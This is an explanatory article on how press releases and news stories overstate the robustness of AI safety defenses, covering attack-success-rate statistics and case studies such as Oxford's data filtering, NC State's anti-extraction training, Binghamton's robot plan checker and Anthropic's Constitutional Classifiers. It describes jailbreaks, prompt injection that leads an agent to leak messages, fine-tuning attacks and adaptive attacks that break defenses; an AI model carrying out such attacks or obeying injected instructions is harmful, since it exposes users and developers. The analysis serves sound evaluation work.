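# How science journalism overstates the robustness of published AI safety defenses

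## What a test of an AI defense can show

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce new text. Companies use these models to build chatbots, as well as agents that act for a user by reading mail, browsing or running code. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons or fraud, and other people look for ways around the refusals. A defense, or safeguard, is any method meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions when someone tries to make it do so. Some defenses change the model through further training. Others leave the model unchanged and add written instructions or filter its inputs and outputs. Academic groups and AI companies publish defenses with a figure for how many attacks each one stopped. Universities, journalists and companies on their blogs then report that figure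 to the public. Whether their reports are accurate depends first on what the figure measured.

Most defenses address one of three threats. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to summarize an email that contains hidden text telling it to send out recent internal messages. A single web page with hidden instructions can reach every agent that opens it. Tampering affects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. An attacker can retrain such a model until it stops refusing. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)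 points out that the attacker need not keep the model generally capable, as long as it produces the harmful information. Success against one threat is little evidence of success against the others. For instance, a filter on a company's own servers has no effect on a copy of the model running on somebody else's computer.

### How testers arrive at a success rate

Tests of AI defenses usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a given test that succeed. A tester collects forbidden requests, uses an attack to try to get the defended model to comply with them, and has a judge (a person or another program) mark each answer as a success or a failure for the attack. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 5%, and the defense is said to have blocked 95% of the attempts.

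Many published rates have a different denominator, though. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, point out that these rates count goals and not attempts. A goal is one forbidden request, and it often counts as met if any of several tries gets through. With n goals and K tries at each, the rate is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{\text{number of goals where at least one of the } K \text{ tries succeeds}}{n}$$

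which can rise with K while the model and the attack stay exactly the same. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart an earlier paper that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The winner had 392 answers per request to choose from. The rival had one.

The measured success rate depends at least as much on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One group of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a phrase from a list of stock refusals counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nobody had independently validated the stricter judge for this use, but the answers favor the lower figure, since 31 of 50 from one model just restated the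 request.

Judges make mistakes in both directions, so a bad judge can also make a good defense look weak. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$(\text{share of real successes the judge catches}) \times \alpha + (\text{share of failures it wrongly flags}) \times (1-\alpha)$$

If attacks on a defense actually succeed 1% of the time, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will report a success rate of about 6%. Rando and colleagues describe the opposite case, a defense that uses the judge's own model as its output filter. This defense always scores perfectly, because the filter removes every answer the judge would flag, and any attack that gets past the filter also gets past the judge. A defense that refuses every request also scores perfectly, so a success rate should be reported with a measure of how useful the system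 remains.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Every rate depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), says a threat model should specify the attacker's goal, how much of the system the attacker can see, how many queries the attacker may send, whether the attack must escape notice, and how much computing, time and money are available. Some attackers see only the text the model returns, as an ordinary customer does, while others have the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input will affect the output. A defense may stop the first kind of attacker but not the second, so two tests of it can give different results and both be correct.

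The most important assumption in a test of a publicized defense is whether the attacker knows about the defense. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks prepared without the defense in mind. It takes little effort to run and can be repeated, and researchers can use the same attacks on two defenses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the particular defense by studying how it works, trying an attack, and revising it based on the result.

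A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows only that the defense handles those attacks. They were usually listed because they worked against some earlier model, and the people building the new defense could read them and train on them. An attacker can use other attacks, and has a reason to once the listed ones stop working. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They argue that a defense should be judged by how often it fails against the strongest attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Computer security has long assumed such an attacker. They also point out that researchers often test a defense with an automatic attack program from an older paper, without adjusting the program to that defense. This is easy to mistake for a hard test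 because the program does search for weaknesses.

Most attacks have adjustable settings, so even a thorough search with one attack can miss many weaknesses if it tries only one setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) compared the success rate of an attack's best single setting with the combined rate of all the settings tested, for two families of attack and three models. The combined rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher.

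Adaptive tests can be harsher than real attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5 warns that fixed lists of attacks can give "a false sense of security", but it also calls the threat model of its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker in those tests practices on the test scenarios and gets many tries at each, while most real attackers do not know how their target is set up and run a growing risk of detection with each try. The success rate in an adaptive test therefore probably overestimates what a casual attacker will manage, but it is not an upper limit on what a better attacker could do. Tests also differ in how closely the attacker adapts to the target. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks, the attacking program had practiced against earlier models before the company used it on the new one.

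### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose that 5% of attempts against some defense succeed, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.95. The chance that 50 in a row all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 8%. So the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

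or in general $1-(1-p)^K$ for a success rate p and K attempts. Ten attempts already give 40%. For someone who needs only one harmful answer and can try all afternoon, "blocks 95%" is not much of an obstacle.

Independence is only an assumption, and measured results depart from it. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported, a single strong prompt injection got through Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The formula can be set against what happened with more tries:

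| Attempts | Formula, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The shortfall probably arises because targets differ in how easily they can be attacked, and repeated attempts rarely succeed against the most resistant ones. Tests of Claude Opus 5 on tasks where the model operates a computer screen show a starker difference. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded across 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts on each. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios (66%) would have had at least one successful attack. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the success rate was therefore around 7.5%.

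The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, since an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the fortieth attempt than on the first. Either way, more tries help the attacker, often by a lot. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, in plain words with no jailbreak. Their stricter judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests (an informal reading by hand gave about 42%). A success rate published without the number of tries could therefore make the same model look nearly safe or vulnerable to half the requests.

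### What it means when nobody succeeds

A test in which every attack fails can put an upper bound on a defense's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Suppose 300 testers each make one attempt on a defense and all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 300 straight failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Statisticians customarily set the upper bound at the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n attempts, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. For 300 testers the 95% upper bound is 1%, so the data are compatible with a defense that fails once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of including a success.

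The rule is a standard tool in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* presents it with a warning that a side effect's absence from a trial does not mean the drug is free of side effects. Kaur (2026), from the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, applies the rule to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean run on a well-known list of 520 harmful prompts gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur partly defends such tests. If the true failure rate is 1%, a run of 299 prompts would come back clean by chance less than 5% of the time, so a modest test is good evidence about common failures. But if a failure happens once in a thousand prompts, the 520-prompt test comes back clean 59% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence that such a failure is absent.

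These calculations apply only to attackers like those who took part. The 3/n bound assumes that the next attempt comes from the same population as the tested ones, which excludes a more skilled attacker or one who has read the paper describing the defense. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking two populations, zero failures in one puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the other. Drug trials have a similar problem. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that trial participants often differ from the people who later take the drug, and that studies that look carefully for side effects find more of them.

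It is also hard to count the independent trials in a test. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if each probe is shaped by the reply to the last. Prompts written from a common template aren't fully independent either. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation between them, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to about 2%.

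In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract secrets from an AI assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, by emailing it. According to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody got the secret. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.05% if each email counts as a trial, or 0.15% if each person does. Either is impressive, and Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection makes these attacks much harder. Willison still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts give "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

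### Six checks for overstatement

A report overstates a defense when it claims protection against more attacks, on more systems or for longer than the test covered. Readers can check for this by comparing the claim with the test, and six questions are enough to do so.

1. Which attacks did the testers use? A list of known prompts, one automatic program and a team of specialists support very different claims, and a test of jailbreaks supports none about prompt injection.
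2. Which models did they test? In the coding tests with reasoning switched off, the same attacking program succeeded in 0.41% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 17.44% on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so results do not carry over even within one company's products.
3. Did the attacker know the defense, and have a chance to adapt to it?
4. What counted as success? This takes in the judge, the number of tries and the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity in one published test, and found that answering them would have clearly broken the developer's policy in just one case.
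5. Who ran the test? Inventors who test their own defense have a stake in the result and usually stop attacking sooner than an enemy would. A company testing its own product is in the same position, however careful its report.
6. How long did the test last, and on what date? A weekend's testing does not speak for a year of use. Rando and colleagues add that developers often update closed models without notice, so the system a reader uses may no longer be the one that the testers attacked.

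A failed check means that the claim goes beyond its evidence. The defense may still turn out to be as good as claimed.

A claim about a defense can become broader at several points between the test and the reader. A result typically first appears in a paper or a company's technical report. The university then issues a press release, an announcement for journalists and the public, or the company publishes a post. Aggregators, sites that republish or summarize announcements and papers with little reporting of their own, pick it up. A journalist may write a news story from any of these, and the reader may see only the headline. Some results skip steps. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that with its strongest safeguards on, no prompt injection had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based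 prompt injection* included the number of scenarios in its text and "may" in its headline, so a reader could still work out that, by the rule of three, the result is compatible with failures in about 2% of such scenarios. Even so, "solved" claims much more than a test of 129 scenarios can support.

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Our filter blocked 95% of the prompts we tried," and the press release changes it to "The filter blocks 95% of jailbreaks." The present tense makes a result from weeks of testing read as a lasting property of the filter. The claim also now covers every jailbreak, including those people will write after studying the filter. A headline then reads, "New filter protects AI." It omits the number and extends the claim from the one model tested to AI in general, apparently including protection against prompt injection and tampering. Each writer may have thought the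 change a fair abbreviation. But someone who reads only the headline doesn't learn that 5% of the prompts got through, and so can't estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed in fifty tries.

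## How university press releases widen the findings

Health researchers have counted how often press releases make stronger claims than the papers they describe. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. Coders compared each release with its paper and with any national press stories about the study, 668 in all. Taking the paper as the baseline, they looked for more direct advice, correlations presented as causes, and results in animals or cells presented as results about people.

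| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Correlation turned into cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals or cells turned into people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so for causal claims the ratio is

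$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.18/0.82} \approx 19$$

which the study's statistical model puts at 20. But 81% is only four and a half times 18%, and anyone who writes that an exaggerated release makes exaggerated news "twenty times likelier" has exaggerated the study. The figure of 56 is also very imprecise. Only 48 of the releases on animal and cell studies led to any news, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 211.

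Going by the number of stories in each group, roughly 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists seem to have added a minority of the hype, though scientists often blame them for it.

This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Sumner and colleagues only observed what press offices and newspapers did, and a tempting subject could lead a press officer and a journalist to the same exaggeration independently. They also used the paper itself as the baseline, so a release that faithfully repeats a paper's exaggeration counts as accurate.

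### What happened when researchers edited the releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) used a randomized trial to test directly whether the wording of press releases affects news coverage. Nine British press offices sent the researchers releases shortly before publication, and the final sample contained 312. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and in the control group they only swapped an irrelevant word for a synonym. Press offices could refuse the changes. Coders who did not know the group assignments then examined 2,257 news stories.

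News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when Adams and colleagues had tried to align the press release with it, and 52% of the time when they had not. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. These effects are small, but the trial was unlikely to find large ones. Of the 144 releases in the two groups assigned to alignment, 55 already matched their evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices accepted the new wording for 35 of the other 59.

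Adams and colleagues also grouped the releases by what journalists saw. In this comparison, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence when the release matched it well, and 32% did when the release matched it poorly. But this grouping gives up the randomization, so the larger gap, like the 2014 findings, may not be causal. The trial supports a small causal effect of releases on headlines. A large effect is plausible, since journalists are known to work from releases, but the evidence for it so far is correlational.

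Taschner, de Almeida and Orsi (2021), in *Revising the “Hype Pipeline” Model in Scientific Communication*, object to the usual account, in which hype travels from scientists through publicists and journalists to the public. They blame politicians and social media celebrities, citing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that politicians in Brazil promoted against Covid-19. The article is an opinion piece about an unusual episode and doesn't overturn the counts from ordinary health news, but it identifies a route for hype that bypasses the press office. A celebrity is unlikely to promote a training method for small neural networks, though a company's chief executive could do so for the company's own safeguard.

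All these percentages come from health research, so they shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of AI releases. AI research reaches the public by a similar route. *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, a 2020 paper on human-computer interaction research, describes how findings pass from labs through communication departments and news services to newsrooms, where cuts have left fewer trained science journalists. The distortions are different, though. The closest AI equivalent to reporting a mouse study as if it applied to people is probably presenting a result from a small model as if it held for ChatGPT.

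Auditing AI press releases on the scale of the 2014 study would take well over a thousand hours of work by coders who can tell a static test from an adaptive one. Software might eventually help, but *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021), which tried to automate the comparison for health news, concluded that this was "still a very challenging task". Individual cases can show how a press release widens a finding about an AI defense, but not how often this happens.

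### Oxford's filtered models

In August 2025 the University of Oxford issued a release headlined *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. The study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describes an attempt to protect open-weight models against tampering. Most defenses teach a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, and a little retraining brings that knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to keep the model from learning it.

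Their filter searches the training text for documents that contain at least two terms from a list typical of writing on biological threats. It drops those documents or, in a milder version, passes some of them to a small classifier that decides which to drop. The team trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then attacked them by fine-tuning (further training) on about 25,000 scientific papers on subjects such as virology. The filtered models resisted the attack for 10,000 steps, or parameter updates, and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

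Oxford's press office got those numbers right, and also reported that the filter removed 8–9% of the data, but it made the findings sound broader than they were, starting with the models. The headline refers to "openly-available AI models", and the text mentions Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss, three prominent open-weight models released that year. O'Brien and colleagues tested only models they had made themselves, which had 6.9 billion parameters, a figure the press release omits, and no training to follow instructions. They note that these models are less capable than other open models of similar size. The press release does say that the team filtered the data before training, but not that the method therefore can't restrict models that are already available.

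"Dangerous tasks" also overstates the finding, because no model in the study attempted one. The team used multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for blind guessing. But the result is still an exam score, and making a weapon takes more than exam knowledge.

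EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on filtering, was clearer about what "resist" means in its announcement, *Deep Ignorance*. It counted a model as resistant if its exam score after the attack stayed below that of the ordinary, unfiltered model. All the models' scores rose under attack, including those of the filtered ones. But in Oxford's release, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the paper's two lead authors, said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". By EleutherAI's account, it did acquire some of the tested knowledge, but less of it. EleutherAI also wrote that it was claiming "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and did not expect the filter to survive unlimited training on good data.

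The most serious omission from Oxford's release is a limit that O'Brien and colleagues state in their abstract. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt, as a search tool would. To test this, they had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the source abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, blocked this. But when the team first fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract, every defense they had tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together, a finding the release also omits.

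O'Brien and colleagues partly excuse the weakness by arguing that if a search tool can find the information, so can a person, and the model adds little. That seems fair for a fact anyone can look up. It is less convincing for someone who has the right papers but can't understand them, since language models are good at explaining papers.

The release also makes the attack sound more demanding than the paper does. It describes the filter as resilient "even under sustained adversarial attack", while O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars at rental prices of a few dollars per chip-hour. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material, and report that the dataset and exam they used cost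 more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, the defense mainly hinders people who lack data.

Other work on filtering from around the same time gives further reason to be cautious about the headline. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text sometimes made models *less* robust to certain attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the Maini group's models, they found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues, who studied the removal of specific capabilities from much smaller models, got results closer to those of O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for behavior that takes no special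 knowledge, such as insults or a willingness to help with crime. This is still a hypothesis, but a headline about "dangerous tasks" in general covers both the knowledge and the behavior.

Oxford's press release could have included the limits, as EleutherAI's announcement did. EleutherAI put one of its three main results under the heading "Data Filtering Does Not Prevent In-Context Retrieval" and called the results negative in the text below. EleutherAI had more room and was writing for people who build models, but Oxford needed only one sentence. An accurate headline, such as "Filtered data makes small open AI models harder to retrain on biothreats", would have had twelve words, the same number as Oxford's.

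### North Carolina State's "first-ever defense"

NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025) describes a defense against model theft, in which an attacker who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the outputs tries to calculate its parameters and copy it. Such a defense protects the model's owner but does nothing to prevent harmful answers.

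The attack looks for inputs at which a single neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network, switches on or off. How the output changes there reveals the neuron's parameters. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) adds a training penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer. Neurons that are nearly alike should switch together, so that the attacker can't tell their contributions apart.

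| Check | Wording of the release | What Kurian and Aysu tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | "effectively protects against these attacks" | An existing extraction attack, with its earlier settings |
| Models | Neural networks, "including large language models such as ChatGPT" | Networks of 6,280 to 100,480 parameters, trained on handwritten digits or random data |
| Attacker's knowledge | No mention | No attack designed around the defense |
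| What counted as success | "unable to extract the parameters" | No extraction within the time limit |
| Tester | The inventors | The inventors |
| Duration | Attacks that "lasted for days" | 48 hours |

The mention of ChatGPT makes both the threat and the defense seem broader than the paper shows. Aysu said in the release that the attacks had so far worked only against neural networks, then added that many commercial systems are neural networks, including ChatGPT. A reader will conclude that thieves can already copy ChatGPT this way. According to the paper, nobody had yet demonstrated these attacks on a large language model. The models in the Oxford study were modest in size, yet they were nearly 70,000 times larger than the largest network that Kurian and Aysu defended.

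"First-ever" is closer to a warning than a recommendation, because no attacker had yet had a reason to study a defense of this kind. The 48-hour limit was longer than the 36 hours in earlier work, and the same attack had needed less than four hours against unprotected networks. The result therefore shows that the defense stopped the attack as it then existed, but it is little evidence that the defense would stop a revised version.

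Kurian and Aysu write that the defense "does not improve the theoretical security" of a network and only makes the search harder in practice. For one network, they calculate how often a random input would separate the two least similar neurons in the protected layer, and find that the defense lowers this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017, a 435-fold reduction. The small number is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try many inputs. If each input is an independent try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is $1-(1-0.0017)^{1000}$, about 82%, and the ordinary attack on that network already used more than five million queries. Separating one pair of neurons would not by itself be enough to steal the model.

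Some of the widening had already happened in the paper, where Kurian and Aysu write that their work shows networks "can be robustly protected from model stealing threats". Under the method of the 2014 health study, a release that repeated this claim would have counted as accurate, because the method compares releases only with the papers they describe.

The release does include a caveat near the end, where Aysu says that people who try to get around security measures "will eventually find a way around them". A year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues found one by adapting the attack to the defense, which raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% on six networks (*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, 2026). But few people read to the end of a release, and those who do can't learn from such a general remark what the inventors had left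 untested.

Later versions kept the release's strong claim but changed other details. AlphaGalileo, a service that distributes research news, republished the release with a disclaimer of responsibility for its accuracy. The university's own follow-up, NC State's *Protecting the IP of AI Systems*, repeated the phrase "effectively protects" but improved on the release by adding that the researchers had found a way to stop the attacks "for now". A headline on the news site The Brighter Side widened the claim by calling the technique a defense against "cyberattacks on AI models", a category that includes far more than the theft of parameters.

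### Binghamton's robot defense

Binghamton University's press release of October 2026 has a milder headline, saying that researchers "developed a defense" for robots. One of the researchers calls it "reasonably accurate". Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) had described the method, PROTEA, in a January paper of the same name. A household robot may use a language model to turn "serve coffee" into a list of actions, and an attacker who tampers with that model can add harmful ones, such as pouring detergent into the coffee maker. PROTEA uses another language model to check the plan one action at a time, with an updated description of the objects involved.

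To test it, Altaweel and colleagues started from 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviors from a list of 91 that they had written by hand. In the harder cases they scattered the harmful actions among innocent ones. They compared PROTEA with the obvious alternative, which is to show the model the whole plan and ask whether it is malicious. Precision is the share of flagged plans that really were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the method flagged. For three of the six models they tried, the results were these:

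| Model acting as judge | Precision, simply asking | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, simply asking | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.689 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

With the stronger judges, PROTEA caught no more attacks than a plain question did, and it raised many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmless rose from 7% to 31%. The judges saw one action at a time and treated a walk toward the trash can as malicious. The other three models had missed far more attacks when simply asked (Phi-4 caught only 51% of the malicious plans), and PROTEA improved their recall substantially. Altaweel and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that simply asking may be enough for models that reason step by step.

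"Reasonably accurate" fits a recall above 0.9 but is generous for a precision of 0.689. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless, than they did in a dataset full of attacks. All six models had their lowest recall on plans to throw away something important, such as keys or a phone.

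Altaweel and colleagues wrote the harmful behaviors without trying to fool PROTEA, so the test was static. All the scores come from written plans that the team had checked in a simulator. The team did have a real robot drop a medicine container in the trash, but that was to show that a robot could carry out a malicious plan.

None of this makes Binghamton's headline false, because researchers can develop a mediocre defense. The headline is restrained compared with the other two releases. But whether PROTEA works better than simply asking matters most to anyone who owns such a robot, and they can't learn that from "developed a defense" or "reasonably accurate."

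### Why scientists approve these releases

Scientists share responsibility for exaggerated press releases. Sumner and colleagues point out that scientists usually help to draft releases and that universities do not issue them without the scientists' approval. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said that their own releases had exaggerated. The AI cases fit this pattern, since the strongest sentence in Oxford's release is a quotation from a lead author, and so is "effectively protects" in NC State's.

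Sumner and colleagues trace the problem mainly to competition and self-promotion among universities, combined with pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. In *Hype in science communication*, 24 quantum physicists in five focus groups acknowledged that scientists help create hype and use it to secure funding, though they were uneasy about this and tended to blame the academic system. In NC State's release, the researchers were unusually frank about what they hoped to gain. Kurian said they were open to working with industry partners, and after the caveat about hackers, Aysu expressed hope for future sources of funding.

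Exaggeration may not increase news coverage. In the 2014 study, 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice got into the news, against 52% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but a real advantage of up to 21 percentage points could not be ruled out. The randomized trial is more reassuring for cautious writers, since 55% of releases got coverage whether or not Adams and colleagues had tried to align their claims with the evidence. Funders, companies and university managers also read releases, and neither study measured how exaggeration affects them. A scientist could therefore accept that caution doesn't reduce news coverage and still expect a claim such as "first-ever" to help win the next grant.

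Ben Goldacre, the medical researcher who wrote *Bad Science*, proposed a way to change the incentive. According to Science Media Centre NZ, he wanted journals to treat the press release as part of the publication, hold authors to account for exaggerated claims in it, and print letters about misrepresentations as they do for the paper. Under that rule, the Oxford study's lead author would have had to defend "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" to people who had read the abstract. Attention alone may also help. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that overstated causal claims in health press releases became less common after the 2014 study appeared, although natural fluctuation could also explain the drop.

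## How the press reported Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic developed, tested and publicized the system itself. It published a technical paper and a post for general readers, and invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. Within ten days of the announcement, Anthropic reported that someone had beaten that version.

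*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, each a language model trained to spot forbidden content. The input filter checks the user's message. The output filter checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, and at each word fragment it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A model uses the list to write training questions and answers, and the team has them translated, reworded and disguised the way a jailbreaker would. When a new danger comes up, the team can edit the list and retrain the filters.

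Sharma and colleagues wanted the filters to prevent universal jailbreaks, not every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs reliable, detailed help with most of them.

### Two tests of two systems

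For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Over two months, these participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks (the central estimate is 4,720), and none found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

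The second test used machine-written jailbreak prompts instead of human attackers. The team ran the prompts against an updated system with smaller filters, and the attack success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Updated version |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
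| Attacks | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 machine-written prompts |
| What counted as success | One jailbreak that gets all ten answers, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's | A harmful answer to one prompt, with at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer |
| Result | No success | 4.4%, against 86% without filters |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
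| Extra computing | "A lot", with no figure | 23.7% |

The two most attractive results for Constitutional Classifiers, resistance to human attackers and few extra refusals, come from different systems. Participants in the bounty program failed to break the prototype in two months, but it refused almost half of what ordinary users asked. They had not attacked the updated version, which had few extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, makes this distinction in its first paragraph. It says that the prototype resisted people, "albeit with high overrefusal rates", and that the updated version had similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations".

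The post leaves out other limits in the paper. It gives the fall from 86% to 4.4% and describes the filters as stopping "the overwhelming majority of jailbreaks", without mentioning that all the prompts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons. The low refusal figure also depends on this narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method to cover the full range of weapons from the first test, the filters wrongly blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point increase is not statistically significant, because it amounts to only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

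The 86% needs care too, because the team measured it only on prompts that had already gotten a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a random sample of the prompts people wrote during the bounty program. About 14% of those succeeded against Claude without filters, and 0.5% against the prototype. So 86% is not the rate at which people normally jailbreak Claude. The filters still look good in this comparison, since they stopped roughly 95% of the otherwise successful attacks in both sets.

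The machine-written prompts were a harder test than a list of old jailbreaks, since some used techniques absent from the filters' training and some were meant to defeat filters of this kind. But the test was still static, because no attacker revised a prompt after seeing it fail against the updated system. The team also set the filters' thresholds by checking how many attacks they caught in its own jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

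### What the news stories kept

Many stories combined the two tests. VentureBeat described the prototype, then wrote that the researchers had tested Claude with and without it and cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It went on to the bounty program without mentioning an updated version. A reader would conclude that one system had resisted 3,000 hours of human attack and also added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. VentureBeat also wrote that the 10,000 prompts were used to train the filters, although Anthropic had used them as the test. If VentureBeat had been right, the 4.4% would have meant little, because the filters would have been tested on their own training data.

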